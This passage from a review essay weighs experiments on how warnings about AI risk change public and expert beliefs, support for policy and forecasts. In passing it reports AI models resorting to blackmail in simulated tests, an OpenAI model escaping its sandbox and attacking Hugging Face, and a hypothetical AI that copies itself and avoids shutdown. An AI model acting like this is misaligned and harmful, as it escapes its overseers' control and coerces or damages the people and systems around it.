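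The fear article raised ratings of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of people who read the fear article called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The pattern was the same for existential risk when participants judged how likely a catastrophe was within five and ten years.

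The student had no standard for judging accuracy, and over short periods it is not obvious whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% even if progress is very fast, and many people would call that extremely low. By that benchmark, a reader who stopped answering "extremely low" for the next five years out of fear may have become less accurate.

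The hope article also raised perceived risk, whereas hope lowered it in Bilandzic and colleagues' climate experiment. The most likely reason is that almost everyone has heard of climate change, while many readers of the AI article were learning about the danger for the first time, so even a hopeful article warned them of it.

Readers found the fear article less credible, which offset some of its effect on perceived risk. Credibility also mattered for policy support. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance. These readers trusted their article more and were more inclined to believe that regulation would work. The fear article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, and people who felt more hopeful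 supported the pause less. Compared with the control group, readers of the fear article and readers of the hope article had somewhat stronger intentions to look up more information and talk about the subject.

The student wrote only one article for each emotion, so something other than emotion may explain the differences. The hope article described safety work that the fear article left out, and learning about that work is a good reason to think a catastrophe less likely. The evidence that fear, efficacy and credibility explain the differences is also weaker than the evidence from comparing the groups, because the student randomly assigned only the articles. The student admitted testing too many things without firm hypotheses and asked readers to treat the results with caution.

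Credibility may also explain an unexpected result about jobs. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave three groups of Americans expert forecasts that AI able to replace workers in a wide range of professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the 2,440 participants barely changed their views on when jobs would disappear. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job, although it should have been the least frightening. Menon and Zhang suggest people found it easier to believe.

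Menon and Zhang describe people's beliefs as stubborn, but the stubbornness probably did little harm to the accuracy of those beliefs. The three forecasts were up to 34 years apart, so people who believed whichever one they read would have ended up with three incompatible sets of beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, asked in 2026 about AI that outperforms most professionals, gave a median of 2050. By that standard, people who dismissed the 2026 forecast lost no accuracy. Menon and Zhang asked for dates, so someone could eventually score the answers.

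### What a warning contains and how it is worded

The Oxford articles differed in both facts and tone, but an experiment on a different question kept the facts the same. Critics complain that writers mislead the public when they describe AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this claim on 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Participants answered questions before and after reading a packet of three articles. Some packets were about large language models and others about recommendation systems, and the team wrote two versions of each. For example, models "behave in ways" that contradict theory in one version and "exhibit patterns" that challenge it in the other.

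The human wording made little or no difference to people's views. Powdthavee and colleagues' emotional climate letters also did no better than a factual report. But swapping verbs is a milder change than adding a child in danger, so the wording result doesn't show that frightening language has no effect.

A fifth packet, labelled "Doomsday", had different content from the others. Its 97 readers got excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues included it to check that a single reading session could shift opinion at all, and it did. They compared each reader's answers before and after using a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there was a change than if there was none. Belief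 that AI is good for society fell (Bayes factor about 147,000), as did confidence in safety testing (37). The result for fear of losing control over AI was inconclusive (0.7).

It would be odd if articles about AI catastrophe left people's fear of losing control unchanged, and the questions probably explain the result. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading. Beforehand, people said whether they agreed that humans may rely too much on AI, for example. Afterwards, they said whether they agreed that humans may be unable to turn it off, which is a much stronger claim. Agreement fell in all five groups. The fairer comparison is with the people who read the neutral packets, since they answered the same questions:

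| Change on a five-point scale | Doomsday packet | Neutral packets (average of four) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.19 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.54 |

The Doomsday packet lowered the first two ratings by about half a point each and raised fear of losing control by about 0.4, compared with the neutral groups. The rise in fear was only about 0.2 compared with people who read about language models, and one of their articles explained that nobody fully understands how such models work. Hou and colleagues did not test these differences, so the figures are only a rough guide.

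This is one of the few AI experiments that checked what people had understood. Participants answered three factual questions after each article, and the team excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine right. Only three of the 100 Doomsday readers failed. But people can understand an article and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Anthropic found the blackmail by testing its own and other companies' models, so its report is evidence both that AI systems can behave badly and that tests can catch them. Readers nevertheless became less confident in testing. They may have been right, if they reasoned that tests had found a problem nobody knew how to fix, or they may have let a bad feeling about AI affect their view of everything connected with it.

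### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already does. The essay *Big bang, low bar* recounts and disputes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The claim came back in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argued that the warnings were convenient for the companies because they came just as people of different political views were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

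AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States, and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

The claim that warnings about existential risk from AI distract from its present harms can be about what the public worries about or what governments do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about the public in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group read five headlines, with their opening text, about either existential threats from AI, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits.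 A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with the control group.

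| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, in the first experiment, more capable of causing present harms too. Only those two effects remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

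The one result that favours the critics is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in May 2024, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The next experiment was larger and found a small rise instead. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale, so any distracting effect is probably small.

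Gilardi summed up the work by saying that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes (University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). Participants rated present harms as more likely, but they rated the impact of both kinds of harm as about the same, which is hard to defend as a considered judgement if one of them is the end of humanity. The scale may not have let them rate extinction any higher, or they may not have taken the scenario seriously enough to picture it.

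The experiments do not test the argument that warnings about one danger draw governments' attention away from others. Survey participants can give every danger a high rating, since worrying about one need not reduce their worry about another, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. Participants also saw the headlines only once, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) separately object in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise people for long.

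Like the other researchers, Hoes and Gilardi measured how beliefs changed, not whether they were accurate. They realised after the first experiment that their "capability" question mixed up whether AI could cause a disaster with whether it would. They also asked some participants about conspiracy theories and about falsehoods unrelated to AI. These questions have right answers and could show whether alarming headlines make people more credulous in general, but the published article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact.

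### What people know, and how long the effects last

One large experiment asked factual questions about AI, but their timing meant the answers could not show whether a message made beliefs more accurate. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and rewarded correct answers. Only 24% chose prediction when asked whether language models work by prediction, by fixed rules or by a form of intelligence that copies the human brain. Random guessing would have produced 33%. Only about 12% came close to the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most people overestimated it.

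Participants then read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and jobs, or no statement. Battiston and colleagues did not repeat the factual questions afterwards, so it is unclear whether any of the statements left people better informed. The optimistic statement had more effect on people who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out optimistic. Opinions therefore moved closer together, which would improve accuracy only if the truth lies between the optimistic and pessimistic views.

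None of the experiments on AI warnings followed up with participants later. Georgiadis suggested, based on earlier research, that about half of such an effect persists. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) provides a better measured figure from British politics. A month after people talked to a chatbot that tried to change their opinion on a political issue, between 36% and 42% of the change remained. If the Harvard attendees' estimates faded at the same rate, their average rise of 6.4 points would have shrunk to about 2.5 by mid-April. The real figure could be quite different, because a chat about British policy is a poor model for an evening on human extinction. But fading on that scale would help to explain why attendees who already knew the arguments well arrived no more worried than the newcomers.

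## Whether messages win support for policy and money for safety work

In the Oxford experiment, the hope article raised ratings of the risk less than the fear article did, but its readers supported a federal AI regulator at least as strongly. Writers can therefore win support for a policy without changing people's estimates of the danger much or making those estimates more accurate.

Someone who weighed costs against benefits would support a safety law if

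p × r × L > c

A law is worth its cost if prL > c, where p is the chance of a disaster without the law, r is the share of that chance the law would remove, L is the harm the disaster would do, and c is the cost of the law. Suppose a voter thinks a major AI accident would do 1,000 times as much harm as compulsory testing would cost, and that testing would halve the chance of one. The voter should support testing if p is above 0.2%, so a warning that raises their estimate of p from 1% to 20% makes no difference. But suppose the policy is a pause in AI development, which would also halve the chance but cost a twentieth of the harm. The voter should support a pause only if p is above 10%, so the same warning would change their mind.

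Estimates of risk should therefore matter more for costly policies, which fits the fear article's stronger effect on support for a six-month pause. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found a similar pattern in a 2023 survey of 1,098 Americans. People who rated AI as one standard deviation riskier were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI development and 0.59 more supportive of banning advanced AI. This is a correlation from a single survey, so wanting a ban may have led people to rate AI as riskier.

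### Support without fear of catastrophe

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm held with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and mid-August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down to rate a message as they hear it. The July groups supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

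Polls suggest that this support is widespread. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, reported in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A message could add at most 14 points to that figure. Most supporters lack urgency, since few voters in Jain's poll, taken a week earlier, named AI as one of their most important issues.

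The preference also holds outside the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries, asking people to choose between policy packages whose features varied at random. People generally put safety before innovation, and this preference was strongest among those who saw AI as risky.

### An incident that persuaded conservatives

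The July groups supported the policies, but Engagious failed to convince many participants that catastrophe was plausible. The script argued that they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the two rounds, details emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants in the August groups had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

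This is weak evidence of cause and effect. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other things between the rounds. For example, the August script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising. People in focus groups also influence one another, and the summary doesn't give the number of participants. It names no client, but it calls the case for AI the "opposition" script, so the work was probably meant to help a campaign for regulation. The optimistic script may have seemed weak only because nobody tried as hard to improve it.

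The incident was still better evidence than the executives' opinions, at least for some dangers. It showed that an AI system can break out of a test and attack other computers, but it was much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. Engagious designed the script to begin with familiar problems, such as jobs and data centres, to make the speaker more credible on catastrophe. But people who accept a warning about extinction because the speaker was right about data centres have little evidence for it.

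### Warnings as advertising

Conservatives may have had good reason to discount the executives' warnings. Company leaders might talk about extinction whether or not the danger was real, because it makes their products sound powerful. If so, their warnings should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about AI catastrophe can be sincere and still work as advertising. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are considering selling shares to the public at enormous valuations. Investors need to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and a warning that it could end civilisation implies that it is. Serazio counts Jacob Coxon's resignation post as part of this sales pitch, "intentional or not".

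A warning can be true whether or not it helps to sell AI. Coxon's warning is also harder to dismiss than an executive's, because Coxon gave up a job, and people rarely make that sacrifice over a danger they don't believe in. Serazio does not test whether warnings make AI more attractive. They probably don't among ordinary people, since Efendic and colleagues found that people saw a technology as less beneficial after reading that its risks were high. Investors could react differently, because they may care more about how powerful AI is than about whether they like it.

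### Which dangers move people most

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners talk about dangers closer to people's lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose which message in each set would most move them to act, for instance by signing a petition, and which would least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and people more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

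This method only ranks messages against one another, so the message ranked last might persuade as many readers to sign a petition as the others. It also relies on people's reports of what would move them, which can be badly wrong. LSE's *how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that people said gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but in a test on 350,000 people, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better. Messages about jobs may have the same problem. In focus groups, people cared deeply about AI's effect on work but rarely connected it with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

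In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a request for research funding, Nadel (2025) said that almost no research existed on how to mobilise people around AI governance. Nadel directs Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The trial scored people's willingness to act after they read about different harms from AI, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

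Both studies ranked extinction last. Jobs came first in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, which did not test environmental harm, but well behind the environment in the other study. The best theme may therefore depend on which others are tested. The essay also compares 300 people at a London protest about extinction with 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania. Marching takes far more effort than signing, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the trial.

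### Whether people avoid reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues think that extinction messages fail partly because people defend themselves against reminders of their own death. Wider research on fear appeals gives this little support, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between messages that mentioned death and those that didn't.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own results don't fit the explanation well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern the reader's possible death, but they did better than messages about extinction. In the focus groups, participants discussing children repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, and online searches about AI and suicide far outnumbered searches about AI and extinction. Those were other people's deaths, so they may not count against the explanation. But Trippenbach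 and colleagues also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They say it succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This implies that the obstacle is a lack of familiar examples, and that people will pay attention to mass death if they can imagine it.

The Engagious groups support the same conclusion, because catastrophe became plausible to them after a real incident. Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other explanations that fit better. People find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience, and they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates for AI. The low scores could also reflect doubt about the remedy, since a petition looks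 more likely to stop a data centre than to prevent extinction.

Some of their advice could make people's judgements less accurate. They recommend vivid stories of harm that has already happened, regardless of how common it is, but acknowledge that such stories lead people to overestimate how often it happens. A writer who tells the story of one teenager's death can avoid this by also giving the number of such cases and the number of users.

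Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children would lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They accept that the campaign might produce only age limits for chatbots. Even if it succeeded, the public might support the right laws without learning anything about the risk of losing control of AI.

### What one-sided articles change

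In May 2024, a team of American researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 people to read a mock news article on AI's benefits, one on its risks, or only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects, such as health care, jobs and education. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a similar experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy, for instance in buildings, and others read that it consumes huge amounts of electricity. The table shows the changes compared with each experiment's control group.

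| Text | Belief that AI's effects are good | Support for regulating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI, scale of 1 to 7 | +0.40 | No clear change |
| Risks of AI, scale of 1 to 7 | −0.80 | +0.21 |
| AI saves energy, scale of −100 to 100 (Brodeur and colleagues) | +20.5 | −4.2 |
| AI uses too much energy, scale of −100 to 100 (Brodeur and colleagues) | −29.4 | +5.4 |

After the negative texts, support for regulation changed only about a fifth to a quarter as much as beliefs did. The two changes in support for regulation in the energy experiment were not statistically significant in the usual two-sided test, although Brodeur and colleagues had predicted their direction. Support was already high in the control group, at about 42 on a scale from −100 to 100.

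Messages had more effect on policies that matched their content. The text about saving energy in buildings raised support by 15.4 points for subsidising heating and cooling systems that use AI. Whether a text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. This is compatible with the Engagious result, because neither messenger was selling AI.

The analysis of the 2024 articles excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but had no equivalent rule for the control group. This left 1,330 people in the control group and only 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal in size, about a third of the people assigned to an article were excluded, and they were probably the least interested in AI. The comparison between the two articles is therefore more reliable than the comparison of either with the control group.

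AI has some overall effect on the environment, even if nobody knows yet what it is. Brodeur and colleagues' texts left their readers about 50 points apart on this question, so at least one text moved people in the wrong direction. All the texts also made people feel slightly less informed, perhaps because they realised the subject was more complicated than they had thought. The negative text reduced people's stated intention to use AI by 9.3 points, and the 2024 article on risks reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points out of seven. Both results are evidence against the idea that warnings make the public more willing to use or support AI.

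### Anger and support for policy

Articles change people's information as well as their feelings. To separate the two, Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025) used videos unrelated to the policies they asked about. Their incomplete draft, *Emotions and Policy Views*, reports a November 2024 survey of 3,800 Americans. Some watched people trapped by wildfires in California, with commentary blaming government corruption and corporate greed, and others watched peaceful landscapes. The wildfire video increased support for redistribution, trade protection and limits on immigration, although a wildfire is no evidence about any of these. The landscapes made people calmer and happier but had little effect on the policies they supported.

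Another experiment, on climate change, compared fear with anger. One video showed only the danger from wildfires. It frightened people but did not significantly change their beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies or willingness to change their own behaviour. A second video also explained that a power company, PG&E, had neglected old equipment and started a fire, and that the government had favoured corporations. It made people angry and strengthened all three.

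Algan and colleagues attribute the difference to anger, but the angry viewers had also learned who was responsible. Someone who stays calm can still conclude from a company's negligence that the government should regulate it. The result is better evidence for telling people who caused a danger than for trying to make them angry. However, the result fits the Social Change Lab trial, where anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

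Campaigners also have an incentive to use anger whether or not it informs anyone. Algan and colleagues found that angry posts from the official accounts of American political parties received 37% more retweets than neutral ones. A message about AI risk can blame a company for a failure without misleading people, as long as the company was at fault and the writer does not imply that blame makes a catastrophe more likely.

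### Stories about the reader's own life

If extinction messages fail because the danger feels remote, making it feel closer should help. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. Users describe their circumstances, and the system writes a plausible beginning and predicts what might happen to them next. As they write, it suggests continuations that they can accept or ignore.

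The team tested it on two subjects, neither of which was AI risk. In one study, people wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In the other, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. One control group read an expert's story on the subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the system's advantage over each control group in standard deviations.

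| Outcome and control group | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (possibly chance) | 0.67 |

About 56% of the system's users supported science funding more than the average reader of the expert's story did. For satellite security, the figure was about 71%. The risks felt closer by almost the same amount in both studies, so closeness alone can't explain why support rose much more for satellite security.

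Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. Familiarity probably mattered too, because in the science study the system raised support among people who knew little about science funding but had almost no effect on the others. The team also used two policy questions in the science study, compared with seven questions on finer scales in the satellite study. Loss of control over AI is probably more like satellite security than science funding, because fewer people have settled views on it.

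The experiments did not test whether people became better at judging these risks. People can learn something useful from a story about a satellite attack, such as how much of daily life depends on satellites. But the story takes the attack as given, so it is not evidence of how likely one is. If users of a similar system for AI became more certain that a catastrophe was coming, they would be treating a story they had helped to write as evidence.

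### Money for safety work

There are almost no experiments on whether messages about AI risk lead people to donate to safety work, or on how much people would pay to reduce the risk. The Social Change Lab trial used a petition, which costs nothing to sign. In climate research, none of the ten messages that Voelkel and colleagues tested increased donations.

Economists have calculated how much it would make sense to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, Jones thinks spending 5% of national output a year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a model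 of economic growth to estimate that, in the scenarios it covers, a benevolent planner would give up at least 70% of a year's consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

These calculations describe what people would pay if they valued their lives consistently, and real donors probably don't behave that way. Scale insensitivity is the tendency to give about the same amount however large the problem is. In the best-known example, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked survey respondents what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

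One explanation is that people picture a single bird covered in oil and decide what to pay based on how that makes them feel. Another is that they are paying for the satisfaction of helping, which is much the same however many birds are saved. Critics of the survey replied that it also described the losses as less than 1% or about 2% of all the birds, so people who thought in percentages had little reason to give very different answers. Some better-designed surveys have found that people will pay more to achieve more, though often not in proportion.

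A simple formula measures how sensitive payments are to scale:

payment = k × (size of the problem)^e

Here k is a constant. If e is 1, people pay ten times as much for a problem ten times as large, and if e is 0, they pay the same for both. In Rottenstreich and Hsee's electric shock experiment, where payments hardly rose with the probability of a shock, e was about 0.08. If donations for AI safety followed the same pattern, someone whose estimate of extinction rose from 1% to 10% would give only about 20% more, although the risk would be ten times as costly by Jones's method.

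The size of a donation is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the donor thinks AI is. Scale insensitivity would also limit what a campaign could gain by exaggerating. A group that claimed ten times the true risk would badly mislead its readers, but the same pattern implies that its average gift would rise by only about a fifth.

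## Whether experts' estimates respond to emotion and persuasion

Researchers often judge the public's accuracy against specialists' estimates. If emotion or wording sways specialists too, their median is a less reliable standard for measuring how a message affected the public's accuracy.

### Toxicologists and doctors

Paul Slovic and three co-authors found that members of the British Toxicology Society thought something less beneficial the riskier they thought it was, as the affect heuristic predicts. They found this even though toxicologists know how much harm a given dose of a chemical does, so feelings should influence their ratings less than a student's. A related study, *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996), analysed 312 questionnaires from the society's members, who generally judged chemical risks to be quite low.

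The team then asked toxicologists to quickly rate 30 items, such as benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, from bad to good. They also asked how risky exposure to each would be at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to worry a regulator. At that dose almost everything should get a low risk rating. Yet 95 of 97 toxicologists tended to give higher risk ratings to the items they felt worse about, with a median correlation of −0.50 between feeling and risk. Some of this may reflect knowledge, since a toxicologist who has seen what benzene does at high doses might distrust the regulator's threshold.

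Doctors respond to wording as well. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked radiologists, patients and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 patients survive surgery, and others that 10 of 100 die. Radiation carried no immediate risk of death but gave a lower chance of being alive five years later. In the survival version, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality version. The effect was at least as large among radiologists as among patients. However, everyone received the probabilities, so the experiment shows that wording affects experts' choices but doesn't test whether it affects their estimates.

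### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to test whether argument could change experts' estimates. From June to October, the 89 experts and 80 superforecasters first forecast in private, then read one another's reasons in teams and revised their answers. Teammates voted for the most useful explanations, and the institute paid cash prizes to the winners.

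Because nobody can score a forecast of extinction, the Forecasting Research Institute also paid people for predicting what other participants would forecast. If the experts' median turned out to be 3%, someone who had predicted 4% would do better than someone who had predicted 10%. The hope is that people who understand the evidence will know how others will read it. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who did best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. But the method rewards people for knowing others' opinions, so members of a group can score well even if the whole group is wrong.

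In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director gives the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

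Karger doubts that this shows much persuasion. The superforecasters moved away from the experts' view, and the experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety. Dropouts could also have changed the medians. A commenter on the announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

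Some arguments contained little that the other side could respond to. Karger recalls that some experts based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and that superforecasters replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This pattern could reflect general alarm or a considered belief that governments handle every kind of disaster badly.

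### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the near-term questions but made different errors. The table gives some of the Forecasting Research Institute's published results.

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in July 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |
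| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics | Higher than expected | 9.3% chance | 21.4% chance |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Higher than expected | 7.2% chance | 25% chance |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on all five questions. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, where faster change would have been good news. Fear can't easily explain that pattern, though enthusiasm for their own field might. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

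Karger and colleagues suggest that argument achieved so little because people may look for evidence that confirms their view, and feel freer to do so when no result will embarrass them. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. But people who believed in a real danger could also make extreme forecasts only about the distant future, because, as Karger told Rodriguez, the beginning of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line.

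### What the two sides disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a more intensive study, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading and arguing, the concerned group spent a median of 31 hours and the sceptics 80. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments were not the reason their estimates changed.

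The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that the groups understood each other, because each could summarise the other's case well. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

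The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. Similarly, the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups dismissed executives' warnings but took the attack on Hugging Face seriously.

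One possible demonstration was a finding by independent evaluators that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said that this would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. If x is their estimate should it not happen, consistency requires

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

so x is about 0.09%. The sceptics therefore expected to learn almost nothing by waiting, although they agreed with the other side about what would be alarming.

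Experts in other fields seldom give up their views in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### How wording moves AI researchers

Survey experiments give the clearest evidence that AI specialists' answers depend on more than the facts. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers how likely it was that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by certain dates. They asked the other half when the chance of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 34 years with the first wording and after 17 years with the second.

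Wording also affected estimates of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The average answer was 16.2% and the median 5% when the question covered any AI advance, compared with 19.4% and 10% when it covered only human inability to control AI. The 3.2-point difference in averages is more than twice what chance would typically produce, and the medians were the same in the 2022 survey. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in the 1990s that people often judge an event more likely when its description includes a specific way it could happen. An expert who reads about loss of control can picture a specific scenario, much like a member of the public who reads about a blackout.

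The researchers' estimates were much steadier over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT appeared and hundreds of prominent people signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. But their average estimate of extinction or disempowerment barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2% with the first wording and from 20.5% to 19.4% with the second. Different people answered each year, but the stable averages count against the idea that a year of alarming publicity had frightened the field.

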